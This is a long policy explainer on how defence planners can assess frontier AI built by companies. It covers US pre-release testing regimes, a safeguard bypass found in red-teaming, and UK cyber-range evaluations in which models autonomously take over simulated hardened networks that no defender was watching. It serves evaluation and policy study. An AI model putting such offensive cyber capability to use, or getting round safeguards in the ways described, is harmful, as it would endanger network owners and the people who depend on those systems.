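# How defence planners can assess AI developed by private companies and non-governmental organisations

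## What planners need to know and why companies hold the information

Defence planning means deciding years in advance what a country's armed forces will need. Planners in defence ministries and military headquarters choose what equipment and software to buy. They also choose which threats to prepare for, based on their judgement of what an adversary will be able to do by the time the equipment arrives. Finally, they choose what the state should build itself, either because nobody sells it or because relying on a seller would be too risky. Artificial intelligence now affects each of these choices, and private companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Governments mostly neither fund nor own these models.

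Wrong guesses are expensive because military equipment lasts so long. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines. Formal construction of the first boat began in 2020, the builders should finish it in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. The paper describes planning in terms of two clocks, one for the pace of defence programmes and one for the pace of the science open to adversaries. It argues that planners have relied on the two advancing at a similar pace.

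They expect AI to break that link, and they support this with forecasts that an analyst might reasonably have made ten or fifteen years ago. Between 1994 and 2016, entrants in a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins raised their accuracy on the hardest cases from about 14% to 32%. Anyone extending that line would have expected near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s. The AI system AlphaFold reached it within a few years. The examples come from AI's successes, so they can't show how often trend lines fail, but they do show how large the error can be, which is what matters to planners ordering equipment such as submarines.

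### Who pays for the technology

In the early years of modern electronics, the US government had a good idea of what technology was coming because it was the main customer. Private firms invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one piece of silicon, but in 1962 the government bought practically all of them. The Apollo guidance computer used 200,000 at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, a history of the chips' first aerospace uses. By 1965 the Minuteman missile programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer. A customer that large writes the specifications, tests the samples and learns about failures early.

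US defence research and development fell from 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960 to 3.1% in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021). The share fell even though US federal research funding more than doubled in real terms, because US businesses raised their spending to more than fifteen times the 1960 level and other countries also spent far more. The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), a study by the research arm of the US National Academies, reprinted a comparison by Ashton Carter, then a Harvard professor and later US defence secretary. Carter wrote that defence technology in the Cold War came from American defence companies, with defence as the main driver, but that in future it would come from global commercial companies for which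 defence is a "niche player".

Private companies lead the development of AI more than they do that of most technologies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with nuclear energy, where academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the weapons, and private firms entered about a decade later. In AI, it says, companies lead even at the early stage of discovering what the technology can do. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford HAI. The list of notable models is hand-picked and incomplete, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

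Planners can judge how much influence to expect over AI companies by comparing defence spending on AI with the companies' own. US agencies spent $4.6 billion on AI contracts and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024, and Stanford HAI put the Department of Defense's share at 73%, or roughly $3.4 billion. Generous and colleagues mention a $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were then discussing. Public records omit classified purchases, but the department's actual spending would have to be nearly thirty times the recorded figure to match the price of that computer.

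### The basic terms

Which models count as "frontier models" changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is not now. A frontier model, like other language models, consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Model names often include the number of weights, so the "32B" in OLMo 3.1 Think 32B means it has about 32 billion. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model.

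Anyone can download open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and run them without the developer's permission. More commonly, customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls, and get answers back. Stanford HAI counted 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in this second category. A ministry that uses a model this way never holds the weights, so it cannot examine them or keep the model running if the supplier withdraws service.

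Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train or run models. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and by that measure the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s for AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. For example, it might consist of several hundred programming problems with known answers, with the share solved as the score. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and settings that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A tester who lets a model run its own code and try ten times will usually record a higher score than one who asks the same model once.

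Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as writing working malicious software. CNAS describes them as imperfect and left to each firm's discretion. On an open-weight model, anyone with enough technical skill can remove them. So a planner who wants to know what an adversary could do with a model should ask how it performs with the safeguards off.

### From a trained model to a military capability

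A strong model is only the first step. Engineers must adapt it by training it further on military data or connecting it to the right documents, and integrate it with the networks, sensors, databases and screens that staff already use. Testers must check that it is secure and works under realistic conditions. Fielding comes last and requires trained users, support staff and upkeep as well as installed software.

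Upkeep is easy to underestimate. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS when GPT-4 was still a leading model, says that models in defence systems may need retuning as the operating environment changes. Only the developer can alter a closed model's weights, while several firms can compete to maintain an open-weight model. The paper compares this with aircraft maintenance. For its new assault aircraft, the US Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a maker that offered full access to the technical data needed for repairs. The price difference is a fair measure of what a buyer may pay to avoid being tied to one supplier, although a helicopter's manuals and a model's weights are not quite the same kind of thing.

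The Maven Smart System helps US forces sort targeting data. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recounts how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with a group of technology companies in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. In *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, graded the system a "C". He listed what the corps still needed to become an AI-enabled force, which was a culture of innovation, staff who understand data, rules for managing data, and infrastructure, but not a better model.

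By September 2026 the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people were using it by then. Both figures come from officials responsible for the programme, and they measure how widely the system is used but don't show whether commanders choose targets better or faster than before.

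Even a finished consumer product takes time to reach defence users. The public had been using ChatGPT since 2022. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that it was weeks from joining GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI service. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing and for unclassified work only. Harder uses face larger obstacles. In late 2025, Generous and colleagues saw little ability to use the most powerful models for the most consequential defence needs, which they blamed mainly on missing computing infrastructure and slow procurement.

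The same applies to adversaries. A strong model in a foreign laboratory is weak evidence of what that country's army can do until there are signs that the model has been adapted, integrated and tested for military use. Cyber operations are an exception, because an attacker looking for software flaws may need little more than the model, some tools and a target.

### Why the public picture is incomplete

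Companies have commercial reasons to disclose less than planners would like. A developer chooses which benchmarks to publish and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, so published results tend to make the product look good. Some models stay private. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and it withheld the model from public release. A company may also use a model internally without announcing it, and CNAS warns that internal use can create risks that governments struggle to manage. Companies also disclose little about the models they do release. Developers kept back the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size or training data of several of their largest models. New models also appear faster than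 a ministry may be able to assess them. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025, so a developer may have replaced a model by the time a ministry has spent months approving it.

### A sequence for technology warning

Intelligence agencies faced a version of this problem well before the current models existed. The US Defense Intelligence Agency asked the National Research Council to help it spot technologies that could undermine American military strength, and the council's 2005 study proposed a sequence of steps. Analysts first identify the capabilities their own country most depends on. They then identify technologies that an adversary could use against those capabilities, and list "observables", the outward signs that someone is adopting those technologies.

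The assessment has three parts. Accessibility is how hard the technology would be for an adversary to exploit. It ranges from Level 1 (available off the shelf and requiring little skill) through Level 2 (requiring an investment of up to a few hundred thousand dollars) to Level 3 (requiring millions to billions of dollars). Consequence is the damage to military capability if the adversary succeeds. Maturity combines the state of the technology with what analysts know of the adversary's actions, and its four levels have names taken from weather forecasting. The examples in this table, for an adversary using AI to find flaws in military networks, are illustrations and do not come from the council.

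| Maturity level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | A threat is possible, but there are no signs of it; analysts prepare a forecast and choose what to look for | Analysts decide which signs of AI flaw-finding would matter |
| Technology Watch | Analysts follow publications for breakthroughs | Researchers report models finding flaws in small test programs |
| Technology Warning | Signs indicate that a prototype exists | A developer announces a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software |
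| Technology Alert | Analysts have identified an adversary and know it has an operational capability | A hostile cyber unit uses such a model against real networks |

The two lower levels call for more work by analysts, and the two upper levels call for immediate attention from military leaders. After the assessment, analysts decide which technologies deserve the most effort and ask intelligence collectors for the missing information. The collectors' findings go back into the assessment.

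The council preferred levels to dates because timed predictions are "almost invariably inaccurate". It also expected technologies to skip levels, which applies well to AI. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos fits the third row, regardless of the level an analyst had recorded the month before. Accessibility is harder to capture in a single rating. Training a frontier model is Level 3, but using it may be Level 1 once the developer publishes the weights, so planners should rate training and use separately.

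The method has been tested less than its neat layout suggests. The National Research Council described it as a prototype and left setting priorities and tasking collectors to later studies. The method also gives little guidance on how far to trust a piece of evidence, which is the main difficulty when the evidence comes from a company with a product to sell.

### Five questions to ask of any evidence

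1. **What did someone directly observe?** A test score, a satellite photograph and a purchase notice each lie several inferences away from a military capability. Estimates of compute show the trap. Epoch AI, a research group, works them out from hardware or from the arithmetic that training requires, but where it can do neither, it may infer compute from benchmark scores. A planner who cites such an estimate to support the same scores has counted one observation twice.

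2. **Who controls access to it?** Government testing before release depends on someone handing over the model. Published weights and public records are harder to take back. If a supplier can end access, the evidence may disappear just when a dispute makes it most valuable.

3. **Which way do its errors run?** Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while a company's choice of benchmarks usually makes it look better. An error of known direction is still useful. A score from a hurried test can serve as a minimum, provided that nobody mistakes it for the limit of what the model can do.

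4. **How much warning does it give?** Three weeks' notice of a new cyber capability may be enough to repair an important network. It is no use at all to the designer of a submarine.

5. **Which decision can it support?** A purchase calls for evidence about the particular product, in the conditions where troops will use it. Preparing for a threat can begin on much weaker evidence if the precaution is cheap and the possible loss is large. The case for building in-house rests on whether outside supply will last and whether anyone outside can answer the question at all. Generous and colleagues want a large government effort to find out what threats AI can create, since "Without trying ourselves it is not possible to know." Their own laboratory would be a natural home for the work, which is a reason to examine the budget closely. It does not make them wrong about capabilities that an adversary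 would keep secret.

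## Testing models before release in the United States

Until a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. The US government asks for access through two voluntary channels. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has signed agreements with individual developers. In June 2026, a presidential order added a second process, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Defense's agency for electronic spying and cyber security.

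### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements giving CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, but names no models and gives no results. The figure shows that companies regularly provide models for testing, but not how thoroughly CAISI tested them.

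Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers find out what the model can do. If the ordinary version refuses a request to break into a server, testers learn that the safeguards work on that request, but not whether the model could have broken in.

CAISI also tests safeguards. In June 2026 it examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is a company's summary of a government finding, so it deserves some caution.

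The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so testers could, for example, build a task around a real weakness in a military network, which they could hardly do on a company's own servers. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. This is probably the most useful way for defence staff outside the NSA to get involved, since a military cyber unit will think of questions that Commerce Department scientists would not.

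Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quoted a software trade association that supported the arrangement and called CAISI the "right institutional home" for such work. Within government, however, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed that month over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

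CAISI had published some of its results, including evaluations of Chinese models. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining CAISI in, and according to other accounts, officials had told it to stop publishing. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI.

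### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government networks. Section 3, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

1. **Agencies build a classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop secret tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
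2. **The NSA director decides which models are covered.** The director consults CISA, White House advisers and others in the Department of Defense, but makes the decision alone. Agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.
3. **Developers can ask for a ruling early.** A company may approach the government while a model is still in development to find out whether it qualifies.
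4. **Developers can give the government access first.** Access lasts up to 30 days before the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. **The two sides choose the trusted partners together.** These organisations get the model early, mainly so that they can strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.
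6. **The process cannot become a licence.** Nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often describe it. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 22 October, the government could start work on 1 September, 51 days before the public release. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the order.

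An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, but Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The White House adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

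| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks relevant to national security | Cyber ability |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Publication | Some results, at least until June 2026 | None required |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | It can refuse access, but not the "covered" label |

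### The framework since August

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials explained it to invited companies on 4 August. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the secrecy, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part.

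Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Based on their accounts, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, fewer employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part. The government also encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

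The preference for testing near-final models involves a trade-off. The results apply to the product that customers will get, but the government sees the model late, perhaps after the company has used it internally for months.

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that Kosiba did not name any companies or disclose whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. "Access" might mean using a model on the company's computers, running a copy inside a government facility, or testing its security for classified networks. Planners should find out which kind of access the NSA has to a model, because only a copy on government computers could remain usable after a dispute with the supplier, and even that may depend on the contract.

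The first confirmed review came days later. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the administration had reviewed the company's GPT-6 Astra model before release, and he called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." Neither side published the government's results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

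At the end of September, six companies signed a separate White House commitment that centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

### How voluntary the process is

The best evidence on this comes from June, between the order and the finished framework. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It then released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this phase. OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying this kind of process should not "become the long-term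 default". It made the model generally available in July.

Anthropic had less choice. It released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had imposed them under powers separate from section 3, and the order's bar on licensing did not prevent this.

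A company can refuse the review, but it has to consider what else the government might do. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the Anthropic case affects companies' willingness to comply. Breaking Defense quoted a related objection to the NSA's designation from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The objection is weaker before release, because the NSA would struggle to rate a model it couldn't run. After release, the NSA can test a model as any customer can.

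The pressure may have grown since. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei also wrote, without naming sources for the claim, that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and broadly approved of it.

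Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If VandeHei is right, the NSA's practice goes well beyond the text of the order, and planners shouldn't rely on that text to predict when a model will reach them.

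### What the tests can miss

The order's benchmark covers only cyber ability, so it would not show whether a model can help to design a pathogen, plan a supply route or pick out vehicles in satellite images. CAISI has a wider remit, but it too concentrates on security risks, and a buyer also needs to know how reliably a model does ordinary staff work. Under a companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, agencies must make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, but they will need more than a score for hacking ability to choose a model.

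The framework also leaves out open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This is a large gap because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, if someone discovers it has a dangerous ability, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The NSA can test an open-weight model without asking anyone as soon as it is released, but by then an adversary can test it too.

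The Congressional Research Service warns that testing will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Thirty days may be enough to find a serious cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Testers would more easily miss an ability that appears only after long preparation, because they may need weeks to build suitable tasks and learn how to get the best from the model.

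Extensive testing can miss weaknesses, as the case of Fable 5 shows. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But Amazon researchers found a narrower bypass, and their report led to the export controls within three days of release.

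Anthropic argues that this bypass was minor. The model had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several identified the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the testers had not missed a major danger. The government still acted as though they might have missed one, which suggests that the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has since proposed a scoring scheme.

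Acting on a test result usually takes longer than obtaining it. Security staff may have to wait for a patch, test it and install it on thousands of machines, some of them aboard ships or in secure rooms with no internet connection. A month's notice may therefore be long enough to protect only the most exposed systems.

### The case for secret, voluntary tests

A published test soon loses its value because its answers can end up in models' training data. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The NSA has another reason to keep its tests secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*,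 opposes much of the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

One argument for voluntary access is speed, as Sacks's reaction to the 30-day limit shows. Another is the quality of help that testers get. Congress could compel a company to hand over a model, but it would have a harder time compelling engineers to show testers how to get the best performance from it. Anthropic has promised earlier access, significant compute for government testing, and technical staff to work with the evaluators. But it also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, which weakens the claim that companies will cooperate only if participation stays optional.

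Hickok's main complaint is that outsiders can't check the process. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Academics and smaller companies can't learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with medicines and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and leaves records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine.

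A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* focuses on a different weakness: the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who has met it. The NSA could delay a developer by designating a harmless model, or it could pass a dangerous one, and no outside expert could catch either mistake. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the classified tests and report whether a model is above the threshold, below it, or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision. The memo estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

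These centres would have the advantage of no financial stake in the developers' success. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Department of Defense sponsors all of them and the NSA is part of that department. The NSA also has its own uses for the models. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA has experimented with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking ability may not be the best sole judge of how widely others should have it.

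The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and the flaws they reveal. It is much weaker for the general definition of the threshold, the number of models reviewed or the length of each review. OpenAI publishes its definition of the "Critical" level for cyber ability. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected systems without human help. But OpenAI withholds the names of the products that Astra broke into. The government could publish a similar definition without giving away its tests.

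### What a planner outside the NSA can learn

The order gives planners elsewhere in the Department of Defense no right to see the results. The department's representatives may take part in the NSA's consultations, and experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations. Because a report may never be published, the practical step is to get a colleague into one of those groups before a model arrives.

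Without such a contact, the clearest signal is how a company releases a model. If the company releases it first to a short list of approved partners, officials or the company probably found its cyber ability worrying. This justifies cheap precautions, such as repairing important networks sooner, but not much more, because a restricted release may also reflect a political dispute or a company's caution. An ordinary release is even weaker evidence, because the developer may have declined the review.

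Developers' reports contain more detail. OpenAI's report on Astra includes results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, which tested the model on 226 problems involving flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. However, OpenAI's own assessment describes successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Both findings can be true if the testers used different configurations or gave the model different amounts of help. A planner should treat the successes as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and ask how closely the test systems resemble the military's own.

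Early testing also does little to shorten the wait before government staff can use a model. Officials were previewing GPT-5.6 by June and OpenAI released it publicly in July, but federal customers could not use it through the company's government-approved service until August.

Allied planners know less. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that by August the US government had not made clear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the exclusive American preview and the export controls as signs that access to frontier models is becoming a security matter. Hickok expects that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify models for their use. Those governments also have little information for judging its decisions, since the NSA publishes neither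 its threshold nor its reasons. Britain has a partial alternative in UK AISI, which tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch and so did not have to depend on Washington for evidence.

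## Britain's simulated networks and what test results mean for operations

UK AISI publishes some of its test results, including how it designed the tests and how often the models failed. The most useful results for defence planners come from its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. On a range, the model has to carry out an attack, sometimes over many hours, and either takes over the network or fails, whereas a question-and-answer benchmark can show only that it knows how attackers work.

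UK AISI turned to ranges because models kept getting too good for its simpler tests. It began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests only one skill, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps on many machines. Irregular built its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around whole attacks because models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix their own errors.

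### What a range contains and how testers score it

Experts build a range out of simulated machines, the services that run on them and a set of weaknesses. On most of UK AISI's ranges, they plant the weaknesses so that exploiting one makes it possible to exploit the next. The model starts with a goal, a standard set of security tools and access to the network. The range called The Last Ones simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model must steal data from a protected database, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

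*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which lets testers give credit for partial progress. Testers report the average number of steps a model completed and how many attempts reached the end. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that averages 16 steps has done much less than half the work.

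Each attempt is also limited, usually to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, when a model stalls, testers can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to a planner because a human operator could fairly easily redirect a model that had lost track of its plan.

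### The results from 2026

| Reported | Model | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
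| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In April it failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on the computers that control industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A month later, UK AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges, so an April result recorded only under the product's name would already have been out of date.

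In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). With the best models so close to completing all 32 steps, the range was becoming less useful for comparing them.

Zero Energy is a much harder range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. The company has strict login controls, protected internal traffic and automatic security software on its machines. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. Most importantly,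 the designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. They told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems, with no further guidance.

On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the fastest run took just over five hours and that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

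The models designed experiments to test their theories about how the defences worked, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is also close to one of OpenAI's definitions of "Critical" cyber ability, which is carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", which fits that model's failure on the range.

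### Conditions that make the result too high or too low

The biggest reason to discount the Zero Energy result is that, although the security software ran automatically, no person or AI system watched for alerts or responded to them. Fifteen hours is a long time for the model to go unnoticed by competent staff, who could disconnect a machine or change passwords while it was still working.

The models also started from a better position than UK AISI intended, because a mistake in the router's setup let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence that they could have got through the outer defences. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same opening, the mistake did not make the range easy.

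Two smaller conditions also helped the models. The testers had turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

UK AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do but not what someone who had stolen the weights could do.

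Some of Zero Energy's differences from real networks could have made it either easier or harder to attack. It was small, with no real users or forgotten old equipment. That simplicity may have made it easier for a model to understand, but attackers often get in through careless users and forgotten machines. It also ran entirely on the company's own computers, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. The result may therefore apply better to closed military networks than to ordinary businesses, depending on how the military network is built.

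Other test conditions probably made the result an underestimate. UK AISI noted that the models might do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering them. A state's cyber unit could supply all three. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, which is arguably what a defence ministry most needs to know about a hostile state.

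The small number of runs is another limitation. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model will always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts gives an even less precise estimate, as true rates of 1% and 40% could both plausibly produce it. A larger problem is that all the Zero Energy runs used the same network, so repeating them shows how reliably a model can break into that network, but not how many others it could break into.

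Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores, because every model on a range faces roughly the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that Zero Energy was too hard for OpenAI's earlier model, so the Astra models' success reflects a real gain in ability.

### From a test score to an operation

A military cyber operation has to succeed against a particular target, often by a particular date and without the enemy noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can take over a type of network 90% of the time once it is inside. If the attackers have a 50% chance of getting in and a 40% chance of staying hidden for long enough, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. UK AISI's ranges measure only something like the first of these probabilities. Even taking over the network may not be enough, since the commander may need to shut down a radar for an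 hour without affecting a hospital on the same power supply.

A defender should interpret the same numbers differently, because an attacker who is willing to break into any network can try many of them. With a 5% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 networks once each could expect to break into five, at a total cost of about $17,000 ($168 an attempt). The Zero Energy result is therefore much better evidence for strengthening one's own networks than for relying on a model to disable a specific enemy system.

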